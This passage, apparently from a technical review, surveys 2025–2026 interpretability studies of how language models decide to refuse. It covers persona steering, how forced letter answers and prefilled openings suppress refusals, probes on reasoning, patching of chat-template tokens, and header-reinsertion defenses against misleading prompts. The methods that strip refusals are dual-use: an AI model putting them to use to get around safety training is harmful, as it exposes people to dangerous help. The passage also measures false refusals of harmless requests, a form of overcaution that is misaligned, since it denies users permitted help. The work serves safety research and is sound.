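The assistant tag also evokes the helpful, cautious assistant character that post-training creates, and refusal might depend on the model staying in that character. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested a related idea in two small models. They computed a "compliant persona" direction by taking the model's average hidden state under system prompts that told it to be compliant and subtracting the average under prompts that told it the opposite. They added this direction at layer 20 while the model read and answered 313 harmful requests. In further runs, they also removed the direction at a chosen layer.

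| Intervention | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Also removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Also removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Also removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Also removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The recovery to 96.8% that Zhong and Li emphasise is close to guaranteed, because removing the persona direction at layer 20 cancels the addition as soon as it happens. Removing it at layer 18 does nothing about an addition two layers later. The layer 22 result is more informative, because removing the direction there still restored most refusals after two layers had processed the altered states. Most of the persona's effect on refusal must therefore arise after layer 22, which is late in both Llama (32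 layers) and Qwen (28 layers).

The fall in refusals to 1.6% also overstates how willing Llama became to help. Zhong and Li classed 56.2% of its replies as degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly harmful, and 42.2% as real bypasses of refusal. They did not test adding a random direction of the same size, so some of the lost refusals may come from general disruption to the model.

The persona direction was also not simply the opposite of the assistant character. Zhong and Li compared it with an "assistant axis", which separates prompts that bring out the default assistant from prompts that disrupt it. The cosine was only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and the refusal direction was nearly unrelated to the axis too (−0.12 and −0.06). The experiment therefore supports the claim that refusal depends on which persona is active, but not the narrower claim that refusal is specific to the assistant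 character. Testing that would require moving the model along the assistant axis and counting refusals.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a similar dependence when harmful requests asked the model to play a role. In one non-transformer model, strengthening the refusal direction alone left harmful compliance at 38.0%, and removing the role-play persona alone left it at 79.5%. Doing both lowered it to 17.5%, with coherent refusals. The persona direction pointed away from refusal in every non-transformer model tested but not in the transformers, and combining the two changes worked only partially in the one transformer where it was tried.

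## Testing the required answer format and the first words of the reply

A model can respond differently to the same request, with the same system prompt and roles, if it has to answer in a particular form. Many benchmarks require a single letter, and some software writes the first words of the reply and lets the model continue. Both make it hard to refuse, because a refusal normally takes a sentence and often starts with the first word. Even asking for a list made some models refuse less often, and multiple choice restricts the answer much more than a list does.

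### Questions that models refuse until they see four options

WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested models on both this version and an open-ended one, made by removing the four options and rewording 23% of the questions so that they made sense without them. Llama 3.1 8B answered each open-ended question ten times and Qwen3 8B eight times, and the researchers identified refusals by phrase matching. For the multiple-choice version, they looked only at the most probable next token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

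Refusals made up 10.1% of Llama's open-ended replies and 1.3% of Qwen's. They were concentrated on certain questions, some of which Llama refused in most of its ten replies to each. When these questions were presented as multiple choice, both models almost never refused them. The models also answered them correctly about as often as the questions they had never refused, so the refusals did not come from a lack of knowledge.

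Besides adding options, the multiple-choice prompt used a system message that told the model to output only a letter, while the open-ended one asked for an accurate answer. The researchers therefore tested the parts separately on 154 questions that Llama usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly as multiple choice. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as in "I can't". This probability was about 50% with the four options but no instruction about letters. Adding a sentence that said the question was multiple choice left it between 34% and 52%. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 5%, a drop of 2.9 in log-odds.

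Three wordings of the letter-only instruction gave similar results, and moving it between the system message and the user message made no difference. The options alone therefore explain little of the effect. Researchers can test whether a benchmark's format hides refusals by running the same questions and options with and without the instruction.

Starting with the word "I" is a good proxy for refusal, since Llama began 99.5% of its open-ended refusals that way but only 1.7% of its other replies. However, replies were labeled as refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", so some of the agreement comes from the labeling method itself.

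### Reading the model layer by layer

The researchers estimated what each model would predict before its last layer with a tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer:

estimated final state = A · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at that layer, A is a matrix, and b is a vector. The model's usual output step turns the estimate into token probabilities, and A and b are learned from examples so that these probabilities resemble the model's real ones.

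With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. It rose just as fast for questions the model usually refused as for those it never refused, and the probability of "I" stayed near zero throughout. With open-ended questions, the probability of a refusal opening rose slowly, from layer 11 to 25 in Llama and from layer 16 to 35 in Qwen.

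The researchers also measured how closely the hidden states pointed along the refusal direction, using the cosine between them at layer 11 of Llama.

| Input | Cosine with the refusal direction |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless control prompts | about 0.03 |
| Usually refused questions, as multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Clearly harmful prompts | about 0.34 |

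The average cosine for open-ended questions is about 0.085 higher than for the harmless control, while for the multiple-choice versions it is only about 0.007 higher, so almost none of the extra refusal signal remains. The raw cosine is roughly three times smaller in the multiple-choice version, but this ratio understates the drop because harmless prompts don't score zero.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* explains this as competition, in which a fast route to a letter prevents the slower build-up of a refusal. However, the refusal signal is already weak at layer 11, before the letter becomes probable at layer 15, and later layers cannot affect earlier ones while the model processes a prompt. The letter-only instruction may instead weaken refusal directly and separately make a letter more likely.

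### Removing the components that write the letter

To test whether the letter competes with refusal, the researchers disabled some of the model's attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which bring in different information from earlier positions. The researchers ranked the heads by how much each directly raised the scores of the four answer letters, then replaced the outputs of the top ten with zero or an average.

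In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of "I" rose from under 1% to about 5%. That rise is substantial, about 1.9 in log-odds, but the correct letter was still by far the most likely answer. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers changed almost nothing.

There is also a simpler explanation for some of the rise. Token probabilities must add up to 100%, so making the letters less likely automatically makes other tokens more likely. The published plots show only the letters and "I", so readers can't tell whether "I" gained more than other tokens. The disabled heads are also in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter first becomes probable, so disabling them interferes with how the model writes its answer rather than how it first chooses it.

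Disabling the heads no longer restored the refusal signal when Llama's system message required a letter. It did not restore the signal in Qwen either, where it barely weakened the letter response. Qwen had refused only 67 questions, and its cosines with the refusal direction were close to zero in both formats. The Qwen results therefore support the effect of the letter-only instruction but are weak evidence about its cause.

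### What a multiple-choice safety score measures

WMDP accuracy is evidence of what a model knows. A model with high accuracy may still refuse to explain the same material in an open conversation, and low accuracy may reflect ignorance rather than caution. Anyone using the score to judge safety should also publish how often the model refuses the same questions when they are open-ended.

Choosing a letter in a multiple-choice question helps a malicious user less than writing an explanation, although it does confirm which option is right. A model that picks the letter but declines to elaborate may be behaving sensibly. Questions whose options are all harmful are more worrying. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on such questions in *When Choices Become Risks* and found that forcing a choice often made the models less likely to refuse. Adding an option to refuse reversed much of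 this effect in several of the more capable models. A developer whose product accepts only fixed answers should include such an option and check how often the model picks it for harmless inputs.

The answer format can also change which model looks safest. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), GPT-5.2 was best at resisting pressure to agree with the user when the questions were multiple choice, but Claude Opus 4.6 was best when the same questions were open-ended. That comparison covered bias, truthfulness and agreement with the user, but not refusal. Software can also change the format by accident. One setup in the study split each question into smaller tasks and dropped the answer options from most of them. With this setup, the overall safety score fell from 75.9% to 68.6%, although results on XSTest and OR-Bench prompts improved.

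### How the first words steer a base model

Prefilling means supplying the first words of a reply and letting the model continue. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used prefilling on the base version of Olmo-3-7B. They put each XSTest prompt after the plain-text label "User" and the opening after "Assistant", then sampled eight replies. They used WildGuard to label refusals and harmful content.

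The table shows the effect of adding "Okay," in two ways. The values of d' and c follow from the two refusal rates.

| Supplied opening | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful replies to unsafe requests | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% | 1.76 | 0.72 |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| A full stop and a blank line, then "Okay," | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 2.63 | 0.40 |

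The first row is surprising because a model with no safety post-training refused more than half of the unsafe requests. Its training data included documents with phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it had seen refusals before.

The two versions of "Okay," differ only in punctuation and whitespace, yet d', which measures how well refusals separate safe from unsafe requests, differs by 1.60 between them. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, changes to a system prompt mostly moved the criterion, the threshold for refusing. Opening the reply with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse both safe and unsafe requests.

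Three details make the comparison less reliable. A reply that does not refuse may still be unhelpful. For example, after the version with a space, Olmo responded to the question about killing a Python process by repeating it in the first person. After the version with a blank line, 19% of replies to safe prompts reached the length limit, so some may have stopped before the model answered or refused. WildGuard's input also included the supplied words as part of the reply. Refusal phrases can cause the classifier to mislabel replies, so its labels are least reliable when the supplied words were "I'm sorry".

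Wang and colleagues trace these effects to the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples used midway through Olmo's training. They tested the link on mathematics by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retraining the model. Starting a reply with "Chicken" after a full stop and a blank line then gave 37.2% correct answers, compared with 2.4% without the edit. They did not repeat this test for refusals, so the evidence there is indirect. After the blank-line version, the model's hidden states were closer to those for reasoning examples, and replies averaged about 600 tokens instead of 140. In the Python example, the reply began with reasoning about what the user was asking, followed by a plan for an explanation.

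The benefit did not carry over to other models. In the base versions of Qwen3 4B and 14B, the same blank-line opening made the models refuse unsafe requests less often. Developers therefore have no reason to add "Okay" to a product as a safety measure. A developer whose software already supplies the start of each reply should test those exact tokens, including the whitespace, on safe and unsafe requests.

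### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning begins

Reasoning before replying might improve a model's safety by giving it time to identify dangerous requests that look innocent and harmless ones that look alarming. Some developers train for this directly. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to reason about its safety policies before answering.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested that expectation on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning. The study collected replies to 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts and counted a reply as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labelled it as one. Simple phrase matching could have missed many refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared phrase matching with hand labels on 50 replies from another reasoning model and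 found that it recognised only 36% of the refusals.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and prompts. An AUROC of 0.84 means that if one refused prompt and one answered prompt are picked at random, the probe gives the refused prompt the higher score 84% of the time.

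AUROC measures ranking, not the share of predictions that are correct. To measure accuracy, the researchers chose a cut-off on separate data and calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of refusals and the share of answers that the probe identified. It ranged from 76% to 88%, so the probe was still wrong about one-eighth to one-quarter of the time.

A similar probe given only the first word of the reply did little or no better than chance, so the information was in the model's hidden state rather than in that word. When the probe was applied to positions within the prompt, the signal was weak until the end of the request and then rose sharply.

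Models may encode other choices early too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing those states along the direction that predicted the choice changed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

Still, the probe's ability to predict the outcome does not show that the model has already decided, because the probe may partly detect how dangerous a request looks. A model could represent that at the start, use its reasoning to decide what to do, and refuse most of the dangerous-looking requests. The probe would then predict refusals well even though the reasoning affected the decision.

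### Nearly the same first sentence, opposite outcomes

A better test of whether reasoning matters is to keep the prompt fixed and vary the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* sampled several chains of thought per prompt and several replies per chain. A judge scored each reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full and specific compliance. The table compares how much the scores varied, on average, among all replies to a prompt and among replies that shared a chain of thought.

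| Model | Standard deviation for the same prompt | Standard deviation for the same chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* takes the drop in standard deviation within chains as proof that the chain influences the outcome, but part of the drop would appear even if the chain had no effect. Suppose one of 25 replies to a prompt complies purely by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. If the replies come from five chains, with five replies each, the standard deviation is 0.4 for the chain with the compliant reply and 0 for the other four, so the average is only 0.08.

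Individual prompts provide much stronger evidence. For some, every reply to one chain was a refusal and every reply to another was compliant. If each reply were an independent coin toss, only about one prompt in a million would have five matching outcomes within each of the five chains.

For prompts like these, the researchers supplied only the first sentence of the reasoning and had the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write the rest, 15 times per sentence. For one request about fraud, a sentence noting that someone was asking the question led to a score of 0.00, meaning the model always refused. A very similar sentence that treated the question as the model's own problem led to a score of 0.98. The Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.13 and 1.00 with the same two sentences. This pattern did not hold in general, because some first-person openings led to refusals on other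 prompts and some gave mixed results.

This is direct evidence that the first sentence can decide the outcome, since the prompt was identical and the researchers chose the words. But they selected these prompts because the model's reasoning chains had already produced both refusals and answers, so the finding applies near the boundary. The results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues, whose probe covered all prompts, including many that a model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers. The state at the start of the reasoning predicts the outcome well for those prompts, but when a prompt produces both outcomes, the same starting state can lead to either, and the sampled words determine which.

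The size of that early effect varies by model. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was often settled after one sentence, while in gpt-oss-20b, uncertainty declined more gradually over the whole chain of thought. The researchers suggest that distillation may teach a model the style of deliberation without its function. But gpt-oss-20b is also larger and had explicit safety training, so the comparison can't establish that distillation caused the difference.

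### How much the rest of the reasoning contributes

To see when the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues cut chains off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and sampled eight final replies from each shortened chain. If q is the share of those replies that refuse, they calculate

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all replies agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the reasoning, it was below 0.2 in every model, which is what a consistent split of about 95 to 5 would give. So a short piece of reasoning usually leads to one outcome, though not necessarily the one the full chain would have reached. In most models, allowing more of the reasoning tended to increase compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts.

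They also switched reasoning off and compared the majority outcome of 32 replies in each condition. The outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model improved on both kinds of error. With reasoning on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to answer more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. These results are evidence against the belief that reasoning reliably improves a model's judgement, but reasoning still matters, since it changed the outcome for as many as 30% of prompts.

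In comparisons like this, a change of format can also look like an effect of reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when a model should intervene and when it should hold back, found that cutting reasoning short changed many decisions, partly because it disrupted the expected format. To separate the two effects, the study compared shortened reasoning with neutral filler text. The content of the reasoning still had a measurable but modest effect. A refusal test could use the same filler-text control.

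When a model's reasoning appears to switch between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, the switch usually has little effect on the outcome. Ri and colleagues examined four chains of reasoning for each of 500 prompts and found switches in 15% to 34% of the chains. They sampled 100 replies from just before each switch and 100 from just after, and found no significant difference for 71% to 92% of switches. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of replies already had the same outcome. Of the switches that did have an effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

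With 100 replies on each side, the test reliably detects a switch near the boundary only if it moves the refusal rate by at least about 20 percentage points. Some of the switches that Ri and colleagues call "performative" may therefore have had smaller effects that the test missed. Yang and colleagues also found that in one distilled model, the written reasoning helped to sustain refusals, so it did more than record a finished decision.

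### Starting the reasoning with a safety reminder

If the first sentence matters so much, developers might try to choose it. One method starts the reasoning with a five-word reminder to think about safety. Ri and colleagues tested it on harmful prompts designed to get past refusals and on harmless prompts known to trigger them. The table converts their results into refusal rates and adds d' and c.

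| Model | Reminder | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| | Yes | 31.8% | 13.5% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | No | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| | Yes | 69.3% | 49.1% | 0.53 | −0.24 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | No | 52.7% | 38.5% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| | Yes | 68.1% | 71.9% | −0.11 | −0.53 |
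| gpt-oss-20b | No | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 | −0.25 |
| | Yes | 77.5% | 48.8% | 0.79 | −0.36 |

The reminder made every model more likely to refuse. Qwen and Olmo became slightly better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, gpt-oss-20b barely changed, and Phi became clearly worse, refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones with the reminder. All the d' values are low because both sets of prompts are unusually difficult, so they are weak evidence of how the models would handle ordinary requests.

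A general cue to reason did not help with false refusals either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) put "Let's think step by step" before test prompts for models from four families and found only small, inconsistent changes. False refusals depended much more on what the models had learned from the refusals in their safety training.

None of these tests covers the largest current models, whose reasoning may help more with deciding what to refuse. A developer can check a model by running the same safe and unsafe requests with reasoning on and off, sampling several chains for each, and comparing d' as well as the refusal rates. If d' does not rise, reasoning is not making the model better at deciding what to refuse, though it may be useful for other tasks.

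## Finding where in the model the decision to refuse is made

A probe can show that hidden states predict a refusal before the reply begins, but it can't show which tokens the refusal depends on. Activation patching can, and much of the patching work focuses on the chat template's tokens. If refusal depends on the hidden states at those tokens, that would help explain why a missing header or a stray space can change whether the model refuses.

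### Attention and patching in six chat models

Leong and colleagues compared the template region with the request in six open models: two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless instruction of the same length in tokens. Because models split text into tokens differently, each model needed its own set of pairs.

They looked at attention first. Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions it draws on. Leong and colleagues took the weights at the last position of the prompt and added up how much fell on the request and how much on the template region. They then compared the two kinds of prompt:

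attention shift = average weight on the region for harmful prompts − average weight on it for harmless prompts

When the prompt was harmful, more attention heads shifted strongly towards the template region than away from it, while more shifted strongly away from the request than towards it. One head in Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

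Llama 2 did not fit this pattern well. Its template region gained only 0.025 on average, while the first token of the sequence gained 0.150. Attention heads often attend to the first token when they have nothing to retrieve, so much of the attention that left the request probably had little effect.

Attention weights show where a head looks but not whether the information changes the outcome, so Leong and colleagues also used activation patching. They patched value states, which are what a head copies from each position it attends to. While the model processed the last token of a harmful prompt, they replaced the value states from one region with those from the matched harmless prompt. They started with the most important heads and gradually added the rest. To measure the effect, they scored the final hidden state along the line from the average harmful prompt to the average harmless one:

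share of gap closed = (score after patching − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

Patching the template region in a small number of attention heads closed much of the gap. Patching the request had little effect, and in most of the six models it closed far less of the gap than patching the template region, regardless of the number of heads patched.

This result shows that information about harm mostly reached the last token through the template tokens instead of directly from the words of the request. The models still used the request, because the template tokens had already received information from it in earlier layers. The patch changed only what the last token then received. In a further test, Leong and colleagues copied whole hidden states from harmful prompts into harmless ones. The effect was largest at template positions before the last one, mainly in the middle layers.

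The score separates harmful from harmless prompts with 98.7% accuracy, but it does not directly measure refusal. For a borderline prompt, such as how to kill a Python process, the score could differ from what the model actually does. Leong and colleagues therefore also patched the template region while the models wrote full replies, and the models complied with many more harmful requests. One reply began with "A simple math problem!", which had nothing to do with the request. The patch had evidently carried over some of the harmless prompt's content, so part of the increase in compliance may come from confusing the model about what the user asked.

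None of the six models writes out its reasoning before replying. In models that do, the first sentence of the reasoning can still change whether the model refuses, even though it comes after the template region.

### Checking for harm during the reply

If a model decides mainly from the template region, a misleading prompt that disturbs the states there may leave nothing to stop a harmful reply later. Leong and colleagues' repair moves the check into the reply. They take a direction d that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the template region and apply it to each token the model writes:

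if d · h > λ, replace h with h + αd

Here h is the token's hidden state in one middle layer, λ is the midpoint between the average scores of harmful and harmless replies, and α sets the strength of the correction. Adding d restores the signal that normally leads to a refusal. The table shows how often two models complied with harmful requests under three kinds of misleading prompt.

| Misleading prompt | Gemma 2 9B, no repair | Gemma 2 9B, repaired | Llama 3 8B, no repair | Llama 3 8B, repaired |
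| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed role-play text | 89.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Automatically generated ending | 62.3% | 5.7% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The reductions are large, but Leong and colleagues chose the layer and position for d using harmful replies produced by two of these three methods. The results for those two methods are therefore weaker evidence of how well the repair would work on an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

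Leong and colleagues also didn't test the repaired models on harmless requests, so the rate of false refusals is unknown. The harmless replies used to set λ answered ordinary instructions, and a reply explaining how to kill a process might score higher than those and trigger a refusal partway through a correct answer. Anyone who tries this repair should run it on XSTest's safe prompts first. Leong and colleagues call the repair a proof of concept because the model keeps whatever shortcut it learned.

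### Whether other decisions take the same route

In any model of this kind, everything that affects the next token has to reach the last position. Tokens near the end of the prompt can collect information on the way, whether or not the decision concerns safety. *Reason to Rote* (2025) patched models on two reasoning tasks unrelated to safety, and the last token of the prompt had the most influence in both. Leong and colleagues left the last token out of their comparison for this reason, but they did not run the same test on a non-safety decision.

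One of their side experiments suggests that other tokens near the end of the prompt may be able to serve the same function as control tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced a pair of prompts that both ended in a quotation mark, and the mark had a strong effect in the middle layers, much like the template tokens. Consistent with this, the same model produced hardly any more harmful content when Budathoki and colleagues removed its template.

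*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing control. It introduces SSU-Bench, a set of contrast pairs for models that take both images and text. In each of its 57 text pairs, two questions about the same image differ by one word. In one pair, the image shows a railing at a cliff edge, and the questions are about standing behind the railing and standing beyond it. Another 60 pairs keep the question the same and change a small region of the image. The model answers "Yes" if the combination of image and question is safe and "No" if it is unsafe, so the benchmark tests safety judgements rather than refusals.

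For each pair of safe and unsafe inputs that a model judged correctly, they copied hidden states from the run on the safe input into the run on the unsafe one. The two inputs originally gave different probabilities of a safe verdict, and they measured the share of this gap that the patch closed, called recovery.

In the text pairs, patching the changed word in the first layers restored almost the whole verdict. In later layers, patching the word restored less, and patching the text after it, including the rest of the question and the template tokens, restored more, peaking at 52% to 79% depending on the model. Patching the final token did almost nothing until a certain depth and then restored 91% to 96% of the verdict. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues call the first layer where the final token's average recovery exceeds 50% the handoff layer.

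They also blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking the final token's attention to the changed word left at least 92% of the gap between the safe and unsafe verdicts, while blocking its attention to the tokens between the two left only 18% to 51% around the handoff layer. The final token therefore got its information about the word mostly through those intermediate tokens, as in Leong and colleagues' experiment.

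Each image pair also came with a question about what the picture shows, such as whether a traffic light is red. This question requires a decision about the same evidence but is unrelated to safety. The table gives the handoff layer for each kind of question.

| Question | Qwen2.5-VL 32B (64 layers) | InternVL3 8B (28 layers) | Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, one word changed | 45 | 19 | 26 |
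| Safety, image changed | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| What the image shows | 44 | 20 | 26 |

An ordinary question about the picture reaches the final token at almost the same depth as a safety question, but along a different direction in the hidden states. Removing the safety direction around the handoff layer left at most 28% of the gap between the verdicts, while removing random directions left nearly all of it. When the instructions made "Yes" mean unsafe, adding the safety direction at the handoff layer still moved all 65 verdicts in Qwen towards safe, which was now "No", so the direction did not simply represent the word "Yes".

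Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found something similar at the control token just before the assistant header. In three chat models, that token carried both a direction for refusing and a direction for judging whether an action was morally acceptable. The study also measured how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use there:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

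where λᵢ is the variance of the states along their i-th main axis. Variance spread evenly over 15 axes gives a ratio of 15. At the control token, or its equivalent in gpt-oss-20b, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models, compared with more than 33 at positions inside the text in the three models with published figures. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the control token is the same in every prompt while the words of a request vary.

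The cosine between the refusal and moral-judgement directions was 0.10 in Olmo-3-7B, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The two directions are therefore not closely aligned, but Reblitz-Richardson goes too far in describing this as active separation, which would mean that training pushed them apart. In a space of about 15 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 roughly 30% of the time.

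These results make it less likely that dependence on the template region is a flaw peculiar to safety training. These models may just bring information together there before they answer. But neither study compared template tokens with the words of the request in Leong and colleagues' six models. Repeating their patching with a harmless choice, such as whether to reply in English or French, would test whether the template region has as large an advantage for that choice.

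### Turning a statement into a question

Changing a full stop to a question mark can prevent a refusal. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, gave the open model Qwen3.5-VL-27B 108 potentially harmful messages in three forms. It refused 29.6% of them as statements, 8.3% as questions and 19.4% as questions followed by "Yes". Some of the drop from statements to questions is reasonable, since a question can raise a claim without endorsing it. Adding "Yes" restores the endorsement, but it brought back only about half of the lost refusals.

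To trace the effect, Xu and colleagues used separate prompts and found seven cases where the model refused the statement but not the question. They then gave the model each statement as input, but copied in hidden states from the corresponding question at layers 51 to 55 of 64.

| States copied from the question | Cases where refusal disappeared |
| --- | --- |
| Punctuation mark only | 0 of 7 |
| Last position only | 4 of 7 (5 of 7 at layer 55) |
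| Punctuation mark to the end of the prompt | 7 of 7 |

They repeated the first and last tests at layer 52 on seven new cases and got the same results, 0 of 7 and 7 of 7.

The punctuation mark matters, because it is the only thing that changed in the printed example. Altering it at layer 51 had zero effect because later tokens had already taken up the information by then. This fits SSU-Bench, where the changed word mattered only in earlier layers.

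The 7 of 7 result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the prompts are identical up to the punctuation mark, replacing every state from there on gives the upper layers exactly what they would have received from the question, so the first token of the reply must have the same probabilities as it would after the question. The last-position result is more informative, because replacing one position removed refusal in most cases but not all. The replaced stretch was 22 tokens long, so it probably included the end of the request as well as the template. Xu and colleagues did not patch the template tokens separately.

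Xu and colleagues also found that the model represented the form of the sentence many layers before that information affected whether it refused, so a successful probe can mislead about where the decision is made. A simple classifier could tell the three forms apart almost perfectly from the first layer. But copying the last two positions from the statement into the reaffirmed question closed at most 3% of the difference in the first-token scores at any layer up to 24. It closed 40% at layer 37 and 87% at layer 51 in the 13 cases they examined most closely.

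### Reinserting the assistant header

If the states at the assistant header largely determine whether a model refuses, inserting the header again partway through a reply might trigger that decision again. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* on replies that had already become harmful. They supplied the first part of a harmful reply, let the model continue and checked whether it refused. Most models that refuse such requests at the start almost never refused once the supplied text reached a few hundred tokens.

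The method has two versions. In the first, the software pauses the reply at regular intervals, adds the assistant header to a copy of the conversation and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the reply with it. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues. The second version applies a linear probe to the hidden state at the inserted header, without generating extra text, and stops the reply if the probe detects harm.

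The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The middle column shows the range over four sets of harmful requests, and the last column shows results on XSTest.

| Method | Refused after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless prompts refused or flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified model | 0.0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 95.0% to 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6% to 99.6% | 8.6% |
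| Header reinserted, model continues | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header reinserted, probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

Both versions restored refusal, and the probe did so almost every time. A Gemma model trained to refuse partway through a reply refused in only 47.0% to 61.3% of cases.

The last column makes the method look better than it is because 14.0% is how often the unmodified model refused, while the figures below it are how often each check raised an alarm. Reinserting the header cannot undo a refusal the model has already written. Users would therefore get false refusals on 14.0% to 20.2% of the prompts when the model continues after the header, and on 14.0% to 14.4% with the probe, depending on how many alarms were for replies that already refused. On seven ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge, neither version flagged more than 1.8% of the prompts in any set.

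Letting the model continue works only as well as its original safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests using four methods of writing misleading prompts. Reinserting the header lowered average compliance from 72.0% to 7.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 98.0% to 60.0% in Ministral 8B. The probe lowered average compliance to 5.0% or less in all five models tested. Ministral's hidden states evidently contained information about harm that often did not lead it to refuse.

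Claude Sonnet 4's hidden states are not public, so Zhang and colleagues could not use the probe on it. Instead, they added an extra assistant message after the harmful text. At the greater depths, refusals rose from about 15% or less to at least 90%.

Some evidence suggests that the header makes harm easier to detect than any other late token would. At every layer, probes on a reinserted header predicted harm better than probes on the last token the model had written. In Llama 3.1 8B, header tokens also worked better than an inserted line break. But the harmful text in both the training data and the 500-token test came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise how that model writes. The tests with misleading prompts avoid this problem because each model wrote its own replies.

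The header also starts a new reply, so it might prompt the model to reconsider anything it has written, not just whether it is safe. Chen and colleagues' relabelling experiments showed that models reject more errors when the errors appear outside their own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether reinserting the header also makes a model correct other mistakes, such as a wrong sum. That would help to show whether the header specifically restores refusal or makes the model reconsider its text in general.

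Developers who fine-tune a model need to retest the probe, because the published figures may no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues describe the probe as robust to fine-tuning, and it did keep catching supplied harmful text. But after 500 steps of training Gemma on harmless instructions, one kind of misleading prompt got past the probe 50% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% in the original model.

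Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, even in a long reply, whereas a separate classifier can take nearly half a second on 10,000 tokens. Some harmful text may still reach the user before the next check. The method also requires control of the server, because anyone running the model themselves could switch it off.

### One refusal direction or a distributed decision

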